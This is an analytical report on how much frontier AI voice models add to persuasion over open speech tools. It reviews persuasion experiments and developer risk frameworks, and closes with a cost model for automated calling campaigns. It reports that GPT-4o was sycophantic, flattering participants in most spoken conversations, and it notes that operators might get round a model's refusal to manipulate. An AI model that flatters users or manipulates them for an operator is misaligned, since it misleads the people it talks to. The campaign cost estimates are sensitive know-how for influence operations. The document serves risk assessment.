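The best voice for a commercial call can depend heavily on the circumstances. *The AI Voice Assortment Problem* (Jia, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports five randomised field experiments with 123,946 chatbot calls. Gentle and stern tones worked better than a flirtatious one, the apparent age of the voice had no overall effect, and its gender mattered only in combination with tone. The effects also varied with the customer's gender, the product's price, the type of city and whether the call was at the weekend. Statements worked better than questions, but that is an effect of wording, which any voice could reproduce.

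Jia and colleagues found no voice that was best for everyone. An operator may therefore gain more from testing many voices than from having the single most realistic one. This favors open cloning tools over ChatGPT's fixed set of voices. A frontier model could compensate by following instructions about tone more precisely, but these calls did not test that.

### When a gain over text counts as uplift

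Suppose a frontier voice turns out to be more persuasive than text. That gain has two parts:

Frontier voice − text = (open voice − text) + (frontier voice − open voice)

Part of a frontier voice's gain over text is what any adequate voice would add to the same words. Only the rest is uplift from frontier speech for an actor who could use an open voice. In the earlier invented example, the frontier voice shifted opinion by 6.5 points and an open voice reading the same words shifted it by 6. If the written version shifted it by 5 points, the frontier voice would gain 1.5 points over text, but an open voice would already provide 1 point of that, so the uplift would be 0.5 points.

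An open voice can also be less persuasive than text, as the synthetic voices of 2022 may have been. If text shifted opinion by 6 points, a poor open voice by 5 and the frontier voice by 6.5, an actor without the frontier voice would send text if they could, and the uplift from the frontier voice would again be 0.5 points. The uplift would be 1.5 points only for an actor who had to use speech, such as one trying to reach people on landlines.

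Van Zant and Berger's results suggest that the second part could be about 0.15 to 0.18 SD for a recorded clip, if the frontier voice performed like a person trying to persuade and the open voice like the same person reading normally. That estimate is probably high for English, because open tools already give an operator some control over delivery. It could be too low for a language that open models pronounce badly, because the frontier voice would be easier to understand as well as more confident.

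## What live conversation adds

A recorded clip presents the same argument to everyone who hears it. Suppose its argument for a higher fuel tax is that the tax would reduce pollution. A listener might accept that but still object because she lives far from any bus route, and the clip doesn't address that objection. In a live conversation, she can raise it, and the system can respond by talking about rebates for rural drivers.

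A conversation also lasts longer than most clips, keeps the listener's attention by requiring responses, and lets the system ask what the listener thinks before it chooses an argument. But the listener can argue back, change the subject or hang up, and the operator cannot be sure what the system will say. Text chat has nearly all of these features too, so the benefit of conversing is different from the benefit of doing it aloud. The best evidence is about the benefit of conversing in general.

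### Conversation compared with a fixed message

The largest experiments on conversational persuasion used text. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) covered 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. The models argued for one side of a political issue, and participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

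In two of the three experiments, some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of having a conversation. With GPT-4o, the conversation shifted opinion by 2.94 points more than the message did, or 41% more. With GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.60 points, or 52%. The message alone therefore shifted opinion by about 7 points and the conversation by about 10, so the message achieved roughly two-thirds of the conversation's effect.

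The rest may not have come from answering objections. Seven turns contain much more argument than 200 words, so a longer message might have closed some of the gap. The researchers counted the checkable claims in each conversation and found that each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. At that rate, ten more claims would account for GPT-4o's whole advantage in conversation. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers randomly assigned the model's instructions, not the number of claims.

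The effects of different instructions are better evidence that information matters. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the models to concentrate on facts and evidence, the average effect was 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 when the instruction was only to be as persuasive as possible. Deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the other person's own experiences, did worse than that basic instruction. If rapport were the main advantage of conversation, one would expect deep canvassing to do better.

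Tailoring the argument to information about the participant, such as their initial opinion and their reasons for it, also added only 0.43 points on average. However, models that were not given this information could still adapt to what participants told them during the conversation.

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) measured people's opinions after every reply while GPT-5 argued with them about propositions such as "Social media are making people stupid." They sorted the results into a group of 44 people who barely changed their minds and a group of 40 who moved a long way early on and then drifted partly back. If answering objections did most of the persuading, opinions should have kept moving in the same direction as people raised them. The later replies may still have kept people from drifting back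 further.

### Spoken conversations

Frantzi and colleagues tested whether a spoken conversation with AI changes opinions. They asked 616 people in the UK whether feminism had not gone far enough or had gone too far, on a scale from 0 to 10. A control group of 164 people recorded a short statement of their own views, to account for the effect of thinking about the subject. Everyone else talked to GPT-4o for an average of 10.4 minutes, with a limit of 12. The researchers gave the model one of two positions or none. They told it to maintain any position it had "if tenable", but did not tell it to persuade anyone.

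| Position given to GPT-4o | Participants | Shift relative to the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Feminism has not gone far enough | 151 | −0.96 |
| Feminism has gone too far | 137 | +0.38 |
| None | 164 | −0.37 |

A negative number is a shift towards "not far enough". The largest shift is about a third of a standard deviation, so spoken conversation can clearly change opinions, at least for a few minutes. That shift would be 9.6 points on a 100-point scale, close to the effect of GPT-4o's text conversations in 2025. But the two experiments used different topics, instructions and control groups, so the similarity doesn't show that speech and text work equally well.

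Frantzi and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o argues more effectively for positions it already leans towards, and the conversations support this. When GPT-4o argued that feminism had not gone far enough, it addressed the reasons of 82.7% of the people who disagreed. When it argued the opposite, it addressed the reasons of only 24.5% and often changed the subject.

The difference in size between the shifts is weaker support because it depends on the baseline. Compared with a conversation in which GPT-4o had no assigned position, the "not far enough" instruction moved opinion by 0.59 points and the "too far" instruction moved it by 0.75 in the other direction. By that measure, the "too far" instruction was at least as effective.

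Most importantly, the trial did not measure how much speech added. It compared spoken conversation with no conversation, so the shifts in opinion reflect the combined effect of the words, the voice and the timing. No group typed to GPT-4o or heard its words in an open text-to-speech voice. The same model might have changed opinions just as much in text. The system was also a cascaded pipeline, in which a separate model, GPT-4o mini TTS, read out GPT-4o's replies, so the trial does not show whether a speech-to-speech model would do better.

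Participants' own impressions would not have been a reliable measure of how much their opinions changed. Frantzi and colleagues classified about nine in ten of the conversations as sycophantic, meaning the model flattered people or softened its disagreement. People rated these conversations as more persuasive, but sycophancy was not associated with how much their opinions changed. A pleasant voice could likewise make a conversation seem more persuasive without increasing its effect on opinions.

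Moore and colleagues' study included a much smaller test of speech. Twenty-four people recorded spoken messages of up to 30 seconds and heard GPT-5's replies in a synthetic voice. Their opinions moved significantly further towards GPT-5's position than those of a control group, which chatted about an unrelated topic. But the control group had only nine people, and it needed to be larger because GPT-5 always argued against a participant's initial opinion. Anyone who gave an unusually extreme answer at first and a more typical one later would therefore appear to have been persuaded.

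The test also cannot separate the effect of listening from that of reading, because a transcript appeared on screen during the conversation. Moore and colleagues did not directly compare the audio group with the 32 people who had the same kind of conversation in text. Even that comparison would have been weak, because they recruited some groups at different times. The result is consistent with spoken AI being persuasive, but it adds little to the evidence from Frantzi and colleagues' larger trial.

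### AI against expert persuaders in text

AI models can now persuade people in text better than human experts can. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), 6,923 people chatted with either an AI or a human persuader, without being told which. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Three of the four experiments measured opinions on British policy proposals and compared them with those of people who had chatted about something non-political.

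| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points out of 100 | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, and the best of them could win £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but they still lost to it.

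In the fourth experiment, people could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. The AI's effect on political opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 within five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

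A person who is less persuasive than AI in a typed conversation might not be in a spoken one. The canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers, but in the experiment they had to type. Human persuaders also could not paste in prepared answers or start writing while they waited for a reply. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second.

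To test how much this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI in one group wait about 92 seconds before each reply and write messages about as long as a debater's. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The table shows how many words each kind of persuader wrote per conversation, estimated from the reported length and number of replies.

| Persuader | Words per reply | Replies | Words in total | Checkable claims |
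|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI without limits | 294 | 6.5 | About 1,900 | About 37 |
| AI with limits | 55 | 6.4 | About 350 | About 12 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 4.7 | About 280 | Fewer than 5 |

The researchers conclude that the AI won by supplying more information. Slowing it down lowered people's ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned by about 12 points each, but lowered their ratings of how understood they felt by only about 7. Across all groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims closely predicted how much opinions changed.

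However, the number of claims cannot be the whole explanation. Removing the limits roughly tripled the AI's claims, from 12 to 37, and added 4.2 points. The slowed-down AI only tied with the coached debaters, even though it made more than twice as many claims as they did. If the number of claims explained everything, it should have won by a similar amount. The debaters must have made up the difference in some other way, perhaps by choosing better arguments or seeming more human. That advantage might be even greater when they can speak.

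Claims could persuade people even when they were false. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and people were almost completely unable to tell when a persuader was making things up. In the 2025 experiments, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Someone spreading false beliefs can therefore use the same technique as someone arguing honestly.

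### The limit set by speaking pace

A model can write 294 words almost instantly, but speaking them at 150 words a minute takes about two minutes. Few people would listen to a caller for that long without interrupting. Frantzi and colleagues limited GPT-4o's replies to 125 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), which is roughly 95 words or 40 seconds of speech.

A rough calculation shows how much information a speaking AI could deliver. The spoken conversations in that trial contained about 1,310 words in 10.4 minutes, or 126 words a minute from both speakers together. The text conversations with human experts and AI had a median length of 14 minutes. If a spoken conversation lasted as long and the AI did two-thirds of the talking:

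Words from the AI = 14 × 126 × 2/3 ≈ 1,200

That is about 60% of what the AI wrote in text, but more than three times what it wrote under the limits. Speaking pace would therefore reduce the AI's advantage, but much less than making it write at human speed did.

Speaking would change more for the humans than for the AI, because people talk much faster than they type. The debaters typed about 34 words a minute and wrote about 280 words in a conversation. If they spoke for the same share of the time as the AI, they could deliver 1,200 words, as many as the AI. If both sides made as many claims per word as they did in text, the AI would make about 23 claims and the coached debaters about 20, compared with 37 and fewer than 5 in text. Most of the AI's advantage in information would disappear.

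This calculation may be too favourable to people. Someone who speaks without preparation tends to repeat things and cannot look up a statistic mid-sentence. The AI could also make more claims. When it had to write short messages, it made about 3.4 claims per 100 words, which would come to around 40 in 1,200 words. Listeners might not be able to follow them all, but the result suggests a speaking AI could still have an advantage over a skilled person.

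Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people may be more or less persuasive in speech, where rapport and standing may matter more. They also cite evidence against a large effect from these factors, including a study in which attentive, nonjudgmental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive.

How speaking pace affects uplift depends on what a campaign would use instead of frontier speech. AI callers should have a smaller advantage over volunteers than the text experiments suggest. If the audience is willing to read, the same model could deliver more information in a text chat, and adding a frontier voice might make it less persuasive. But if the alternative is an open voice, speaking pace makes no difference, because both voices have to speak at a speed people can follow.

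### The language model or the voice

A frontier voice product could outperform an open stack through its words, its voice or its timing. The evidence is strongest for the words. Text conversations alone produced shifts of 10 points or more. Frantzi and colleagues' trial used the same voice and the same standard instruction to sound cheerful and positive in every conversation. Changing only the stance in the prompt moved average opinion by 1.34 points, from −0.96 to +0.38.

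Because the experiment never varied the voice, it could not measure how much the voice contributed. If expressive delivery helped in conversation as much as it helped Van Zant and Berger's speakers sell a television, it would add 0.4 to 0.5 points on Frantzi and colleagues' scale, which is not trivial compared with the total shift of 0.96. But people probably hold their views on feminism more firmly than those on a television they have just heard about, so the real gain is likely to be smaller.

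How much of the persuasion comes from the text model rather than the voice matters most for an actor who can connect a frontier text model to an open text-to-speech tool. Frantzi and colleagues' pipeline had the same basic design, although all its parts were hosted. For such an actor, most of the persuasive power in these studies comes from the text model, so it doesn't count as uplift from frontier speech.

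### Could an open stack do the same?

An actor who wants to avoid hosted services altogether also needs an open language model. In the 2025 experiments, models trained with more computing power were more persuasive, by 1.59 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, an open model trained with a hundredth of a frontier model's computing power would be about 3 points less persuasive.

The right training can make up for a small model's weaker persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues took Llama-3.1-8B, an open model small enough to run on a laptop, and had it write at least 12 possible replies at every turn. A second model, trained on more than 56,000 conversations, chose the reply it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A simpler method, training the model to imitate 9,000 successful conversations,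 produced no significant gain.

An open stack could not copy this result directly, because the model that chose the replies was a version of GPT-4o. An operator would have to train an open replacement on a large set of conversations with measured changes in opinion. Hackenburg and colleagues do not share most of the transcripts from their 2026 study, partly because others could use them to train persuasive models. The improved small model was also still almost 3 points behind the best version of GPT-4o in 2025, which reached 11.76 points. These models are now old, and the gap between open and frontier models may have widened or narrowed since.

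The method would also cause awkward pauses in a spoken conversation. A voice system normally starts speaking as soon as the language model has produced its first few words. If it has to finish 12 replies and compare them first, the caller hears silence. The instruction to use facts and evidence causes no such delay, and anyone can give it to an open model.

Timing is harder to judge. Frantzi and colleagues' pipeline waited 0.4 seconds before replying, on top of its models' processing time. It stopped talking after detecting 0.2 seconds of the participant's voice, even if they had not yet said a recognisable word, and then paused for a second. With these settings, a participant who said "mhmm" in agreement could have silenced it. GPT-Live can keep listening while it talks, so it should handle such moments better.

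Yet conversations run with these simple rules still changed people's opinions, and a competent programmer could apply the same rules to an open stack. The fastest open text-to-speech models begin speaking in about a tenth of a second, so they would add little delay. The speech recogniser and language model would probably take longer, especially on a cheap computer. After an interruption, the stack would also have to record how much of its reply the caller had heard, or it might later refer to an argument it never finished.

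None of these four studies tested whether changing the timing of a spoken conversation changed opinions more, so they don't show how much quicker replies or better handling of interruptions add to persuasion. The 2026 text experiment did delay the AI's replies, but by about a minute and a half, and it also shortened them. In speech, better timing may matter mainly because it keeps people in the conversation. The trial of spoken conversations lost 254 of the 870 people who passed its first attention check, including 92 who opened the voice application but never had a conversation. The researchers think technical problems caused most of the losses. These participants were paid and the system used professionally hosted parts, so an amateur's system built from open tools would probably lose more people.

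As an example with invented numbers, suppose a frontier product and an open system both shift opinions by 6 points among people who stay on the line. If awkward pauses make one in five people hang up on the open system before hearing its argument, its average effect falls to 4.8 points. The frontier product's uplift would then be 1.2 points, even though its words and voice were no more persuasive.

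## How developers have tested and classified spoken persuasion

In 2024, OpenAI compared the persuasiveness of GPT-4o's voice with that of human speakers, in both recorded clips and live conversations, and rated the voice a low risk. OpenAI has since dropped persuasion from the main dangers it tests for before a release, while Google DeepMind has added a threshold for it.

### The GPT-4o voice test

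OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people in US states with safe Senate races, meaning those that three forecasting organisations all rated likely, solid or safe for one party. Participants listened to a recorded clip or held a conversation of several turns, and the speaker was either GPT-4o or a person. OpenAI measured the effect on hypothetical party preference and repeated the survey a week later. Participants then heard clips supporting the opposing side, to reduce any lasting influence.

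| Format | GPT-4o's effect as a share of the human effect | GPT-4o's effect a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded clip | 78% | −0.72% |
| Live conversation | 65% | 0.8% |

GPT-4o was less persuasive than human speakers in both formats, and it fell further behind in conversation. Each percentage is relative to a different human result, so its conversations were not necessarily less persuasive than its clips. If a human clip shifted preference by 2 points and a human conversation by 4 (invented figures), GPT-4o's clip would have shifted it by about 1.6 points and its conversation by 2.6.

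OpenAI did not publish the shifts themselves, the size of each group or the uncertainty around the percentages. It also did not describe the human speakers, so it is unclear how demanding the comparison was. OpenAI did not report whether GPT-4o and the human speakers used the same script for the clips. If the scripts differed, the 78% figure reflects the writing as well as the voice.

A rough calculation shows how uncertain the percentages could be. If OpenAI had divided 3,800 people equally between the four kinds of speech and a control group, each group would have had 760 people. A simple comparison of two such groups has this margin of error:

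1.96 × √(1/760 + 1/760) ≈ 0.10 SD

The AI clip's 22% shortfall would exceed that margin only if the human clip shifted preference by at least 0.46 SD. The AI conversation's 35% shortfall would exceed it only if the human conversation produced a shift of at least 0.29 SD. The video advertisements in Wittenberg and colleagues' study shifted agreement by only about 0.15 SD, so OpenAI's experiment may have been too small to distinguish GPT-4o from a person unless the human speakers were unusually persuasive. The margin would be narrower if OpenAI compared each participant's answers before and after listening, as its term "opinion shift" suggests.

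The follow-up figures are harder to interpret because OpenAI did not define their unit. If they are percentage points of party preference, both are close to zero, and chance could easily explain the minus sign for clips. OpenAI gave no follow-up figures for the human speakers, so the test does not show whether their influence lasted longer. A fading effect would matter more for a campaign that starts months before an election than for a message that voters hear two days beforehand, like the New Hampshire robocall.

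Party preference is also hard to change, since many people have supported the same party for years. A voice that barely changes it might still persuade someone on an unfamiliar ballot measure.

### Why voice was low and text was medium

OpenAI based its ratings on a four-level scale in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the company's policy on catastrophic risks. Each level describes how persuasive a model's content is, mostly by comparing it with content people already produce.

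| Level | Persuasive effect | OpenAI's reason for the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Comparable to reading a low-quality article | Such articles are common and have little impact |
| Medium | Comparable to typical human content, such as a newspaper op-ed or a conversation with a randomly assigned person | The model could work like a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce |
| High | Comparable to a "country-wide change agent" | It could dramatically affect elections |
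| Critical | Strong enough to make almost anyone act on a belief against their natural interest | It would be a powerful weapon for controlling states and extracting secrets |

OpenAI set the numerical thresholds for GPT-4o before the test but did not publish them with the results. The low rating for voice is consistent with the scale, because GPT-4o had less effect than a person in both formats. But its 78% result was close enough to human performance that a slightly different threshold might have changed the rating.

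For text, OpenAI compared how GPT-4o's articles and chatbots and professional writers' articles affected opinions on selected political topics. GPT-4o was not more persuasive overall, but it beat the human articles in three of twelve comparisons, which put text marginally into the medium category. OpenAI did not report whether those three wins were statistically significant. If it counted any higher average as a win, three out of twelve is weak evidence, because two equally persuasive sources would each win about six on average.

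The two ratings cannot show that GPT-4o was less persuasive in speech than in text, because the voice and text tests used different outcomes and different human comparisons. An operator could also have run GPT-4o's medium-rated text through a free text-to-speech program, and the voice test does not show how persuasive the resulting audio would have been.

The difference between a low and a medium risk rating had no direct effect on GPT-4o's release. OpenAI's policy allowed it to deploy any model rated medium or lower after safeguards. The highest-scoring category determined a model's overall rating, which was medium for GPT-4o. OpenAI removed both levels when it revised the policy in 2025, saying they had played no operational role.

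### What a human baseline leaves out

The comparison with people gave no sign that GPT-4o was far more persuasive than a person, and an experiment of this size should have detected a difference that large. The result suggests that a campaign with willing speakers would have lost some effect per listener by replacing them with GPT-4o.

OpenAI's experiment included no open text-to-speech voice, so it did not measure how much GPT-4o adds over free tools. If a human conversation scored 100 and GPT-4o scored 65, GPT-4o would add 5 points over an open pipeline that scored 60 and 45 points over one that scored 20, but it would do worse than one that scored 70. OpenAI would have given GPT-4o's voice the same low rating in all three cases.

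A less persuasive speaker can still do more harm by reaching more people. At 65% of the human effect, GPT-4o would need about 1.5 conversations to match one human conversation. In 2023, OpenAI warned that models could make persuasive content almost free to generate, but it based its levels on the content's persuasive effect, not on how much of it an operator could afford.

This argument is much weaker for recorded clips, because a person can record a message once and a telephone system can play it to any number of people. A campaign with a good speaker gains little reach by using a synthetic voice for a single message, although it could produce many different versions more cheaply. In conversation, a person can talk to only one listener at a time. Software removes that limit, but open systems can also hold many conversations at once.

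The result is also old. GPT-Live became ChatGPT's default voice in July 2026, and text models have become much more persuasive than GPT-4o was in OpenAI's test. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, which used typed conversations, AI changed opinions more than professional canvassers and elite debaters did. That result would easily meet the 2023 definition of medium. The experiments don't show that a current voice model would persuade people better than a good human speaker, but OpenAI's 2024 finding is no longer a reason to assume that it wouldn't.

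### OpenAI's later policies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which took effect in April of that year, no longer includes persuasion. It tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI systems' ability to improve themselves. To join that list, a risk must meet five criteria:

- There is a plausible way for frontier AI to cause severe harm.
- Researchers can measure the relevant capability.
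- The harm is severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- The outcome is "net new", meaning that existing tools could not already produce it without frontier AI.
- The harm is immediate or impossible to remedy.

OpenAI said persuasion did not meet the criteria but did not say which ones it failed. It most likely failed on severity, because the company stressed its definition of severe harm, and thousands of deaths would be hard to trace to persuasive messages. It may also have failed the last criterion, since people can change their minds back. The decision to drop persuasion was therefore not a finding that frontier models add little to it.

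The "net new" criterion comes closest of the five to testing uplift. OpenAI's example of a baseline is the tools available in 2021, before Qwen3-TTS, ZONOS3-Mini and the other open models that now clone voices on ordinary computers. An evaluator who used that date for speech would credit frontier models with things that free tools can already do. A fixed date does at least keep the baseline from rising with every release.

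An outcome can also be net new because of its scale, its cost, or who can achieve it. People have long been able to argue with voters by telephone, but one person holding a million separate conversations in a week would arguably be new. Under this criterion, ease of use and reach could matter even if the voice persuaded each listener no better than existing tools.

OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through other means, including its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It also argued that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, and it supported standards and state laws for tracing where AI-generated content comes from. These measures can reduce harm, but they do not measure how persuasive a new voice is. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics highlighted the removal of persuasion from the framework,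 while others welcomed its clearer risk categories.

The 2025 edition appears to have stayed in force well into 2026. OpenAI used the same three tracked categories when it assessed GPT-Live in July 2026. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) applied the framework to a forthcoming model's hacking ability.

Persuasion returned in a separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026. The framework is OpenAI's public summary for the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU AI Act. It also explains how the company complies with California's law on frontier AI. It lists harmful manipulation, which includes influence operations and election interference, as one of four systemic risks, alongside cyberattacks, weapons capable of mass harm and loss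 of control over AI.

The EU code has put manipulation on the list of risks OpenAI addresses, but it has not so far produced a threshold for speech. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks, but says it is still at an early stage in developing a method for manipulation. It describes three tiers of capability for each of the other risks and none for manipulation. The framework therefore has no level of persuasiveness that would require more safeguards, and no baseline for deciding how much a voice model adds.

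OpenAI argues that monitoring a model after release may be a better response to manipulation than testing it beforehand. This makes some sense, because the harm from the fake recordings in New Hampshire and Slovakia depended heavily on who spread them and when, which a laboratory test would have missed. Monitoring can also catch an operator who uses a seemingly harmless voice for a coordinated campaign. However, it covers only OpenAI's own service, and measuring what users there would have achieved with an open tool still requires an experiment.

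### Google DeepMind's and Meta's thresholds

Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) applies the threshold to models that can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts over the course of interactions, resulting in additional expected harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory and expects that it may change substantially.

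By this definition, a voice that talks with people could cross the threshold, but a recorded clip probably could not, because its listeners never interact with the model that made it. The rule therefore covers live conversation, where the case that a frontier voice adds something is strongest, and leaves out recorded clips, which have caused most of the documented incidents.

Google DeepMind measures the additional harm against a baseline without generative AI, and therefore without open TTS models. If a model crosses the threshold, the company then considers what other public models can do when it judges the risk that remains after safeguards. For example, it would consider its own release less likely to raise risk materially if another company had already released a model at the same level with weaker safeguards.

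The two stages can give different answers. In the earlier invented example, frontier speech shifted opinion by 6.5 points and a complete open stack by 4.5. Suppose that, without generative AI, the campaign could only have played a recorded message that shifted opinion by 2 points. Frontier speech then adds 4.5 points over the recording in the first stage, but only 2 over the open stack in the second. The first figure better measures what generative AI as a whole has changed, while the second better measures what this particular product adds.

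Meta's threshold is stricter than OpenAI's "net new" criterion because it requires a catastrophe that only the particular model makes possible. "Net new" also covers an old kind of harm at a new scale or cost. OpenAI acknowledged that Meta's framework had influenced its five criteria.

| Policy | Threshold relevant to persuasion | Baseline | Place of open speech tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Medium: as persuasive as typical human content | Content that people produce | None |
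| OpenAI, 2025 | No category for persuasion; tracked risks must be severe and net new | Tools that exist without frontier AI, such as those of 2021 | A 2021 baseline leaves out current tools |
| OpenAI, 2026 legal framework | None yet | None yet | No rule |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | Substantial, systematic changes in belief and behaviour that lead to severe harm | A world without generative AI | Outside the first baseline; other public models can count when judging the remaining risk |
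| Meta | A catastrophe that would not occur without the model | A world without that model | Part of the baseline |

Google DeepMind has measured manipulation in general. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine studies with more than 10,000 participants in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers randomly assigned people to a non-AI baseline, a model explicitly instructed to manipulate them, or a model without such explicit instructions. They measured changes in attitudes and behaviour, for instance in simulated investments or choices between dietary supplements.

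Success in one subject did not predict success in another, and the models were least effective at harmful manipulation on health. This is a reason not to generalise from OpenAI's voice test, since a voice that has only a small effect on party preference might still be able to talk someone into a bad investment. The studies also counted how often a model used manipulative tactics, separately from whether the tactics worked. A developer testing speech would need both measurements, because a voice model could refuse to manipulate people and still be very good at it when an operator got round the refusal.

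King named audio as a subject for future research, so these studies do not show what a voice adds. But Google DeepMind has released the materials for running the studies, and other researchers could adapt the design to speech.

### Safety reports for later voice models

OpenAI's July 2026 safety report on GPT-Live contains no test of persuasion and no comparison with an open speech tool. The report covers GPT-Live-1 and GPT-Live-1 mini, not the separate realtime models that OpenAI offers developers.

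OpenAI built new tests for voice. One set used difficult prompts from users who had agreed to share their recordings, and another used synthetic speech to cover rarer cases. The tests covered subjects such as self-harm, illegal activity and personal data. GPT-Live-1 scored 0.97 on synthetic prompts about illegal activity, for example, compared with 0.63 for the older voice model. These scores measure whether the model responded safely, so a model can get a perfect score while giving a lawful, polite and highly persuasive political argument.

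The category closest to persuasion was emotional reliance, meaning a user's unhealthy dependence on the model. On prompts from real users, GPT-Live-1 scored 0.82 and its predecessor 0.88, which was not a statistically significant difference. On synthetic prompts, the score improved from 0.72 for the predecessor to 0.91 for GPT-Live-1. Someone who depends emotionally on a voice might be more willing to believe it, but OpenAI graded the model's responses and did not measure what listeners believed.

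Red teamers also tested GPT-Live for scams, manipulation and impersonation, without the service's outer layer of safeguards. OpenAI reported that the model complied with its policies on voice cloning and impersonation by default. As with GPT-4o, this is evidence of what the model will agree to do, but it doesn't show how listeners respond.

OpenAI asked people to compare GPT-Live with its older voice mode in matched conversations of five to ten minutes. They strongly preferred GPT-Live overall, and also rated its conversational flow and handling of interruptions. Their preference is weak evidence that GPT-Live is more persuasive, because participants' impressions were a poor guide to opinion change in Frantzi and colleagues' trial.

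Google relies more on tests of related models. For the frontier safety assessment of its Gemini 3.5 audio models, Google DeepMind (2026) referred to evaluations of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash, two general-purpose models in the same series. For another voice model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, Google DeepMind published scores on benchmarks such as ComplexFuncBench, which tests whether a model can carry out a series of linked travel-booking tasks. A high score on this benchmark shows that the model can follow spoken instructions, but the benchmark does not measure persuasion.

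Testing a stronger text model in place of a voice model is reasonable if most of the persuasion comes from the words, as the evidence on conversation suggests. A text model that can't persuade people is unlikely to become dangerous because software reads its replies aloud. But this approach can't detect a gain from the voice itself, such as a more confident delivery that made the same argument 10% more effective.

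## Cost, reach and restrictions on hosted services

A speech tool can increase the total effect of an operation without being more persuasive if it lets the operator hold more conversations. That number depends on the cost of each conversation, how many people answer the phone and what the service allows.

Cost matters much less for a recorded clip, which an operator generates only once. Willison (2025), in *New audio models from OpenAI*, reported OpenAI's estimate that its text-to-speech model cost about 1.5 cents a minute, so a 30-second message would cost less than a cent. Using an open tool instead would save almost nothing, and distributing the clip costs the same either way.

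### The cost of changing one opinion

For telephone conversations, the cost depends on four things:

Cost per changed opinion = cost per attempt / (answer rate × completion rate × persuasion effect)

An attempt is one number dialled, whether or not anyone answers. The completion rate is the share of people who answer and then stay to the end. Experiments usually report the average shift in opinion, not how many people switch sides, so the example below counts a total of 100 points of movement on a 100-point scale as one changed opinion. Ten people who each move 10 points count as one changed opinion, and an average shift of 10 points enters the formula as 0.10.

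OpenAI publishes a price for the hosted frontier voice. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live 1*, it costs 5 cents a minute, and the company bills separately for the text model behind it. OpenAI charges for the whole session, including silence and the time when the other person is talking. Every other input here is an assumption:

- Someone answers 10% of calls, whoever or whatever is calling.
- A full conversation lasts ten minutes. People who hang up early do so after one minute, with their opinions unchanged.
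- The telephone line costs 1 cent per connected minute, a frontier text model costs 3 cents, and running open models on rented hardware costs 2 cents.
- A human caller earns $20 an hour and spends half a minute on each attempt waiting for an answer. The automated systems cost money only once someone picks up.
- Of the people who answer, 30% stay to the end with a human caller, 20% with the frontier voice and 16% with an open voice.
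- A completed conversation shifts opinion by 10 points if a person or a frontier model chooses the words, and by 7 points if an open model does.

The 10-point figure is close to the effect of the spoken conversations in Frantzi and colleagues' trial. The 7-point figure allows for an open model trained with much less computing power. Both are probably too high for real calls, because people in experiments are paid to take part.

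With these inputs, an answered call from the frontier voice lasts an average of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8 minutes. One attempt in ten is answered, so the average attempt uses 0.28 minutes and costs about 2.5 cents at 9 cents a minute. The cost per changed opinion is $0.0252 / (0.10 × 0.20 × 0.10) = $12.60.

| Caller | Cost per attempt | Cost per changed opinion | Opinions changed from 100,000 numbers |
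|---|---|---|---|
| Paid human | 29 cents | $98 | 300 |
| Hosted frontier voice | 2.5 cents | $12.60 | 200 |
| Open voice, frontier text | 1.5 cents | $9.15 | 160 |
| Complete open stack | 0.7 cents | $6.54 | 112 |

Most of the saving comes from automation, which open tools also provide. Under these assumptions, changing one opinion with the open stack costs about half as much as with the frontier voice, even though the open stack is less persuasive and has a lower completion rate. That rate would have to fall to about 5% before the two cost the same.

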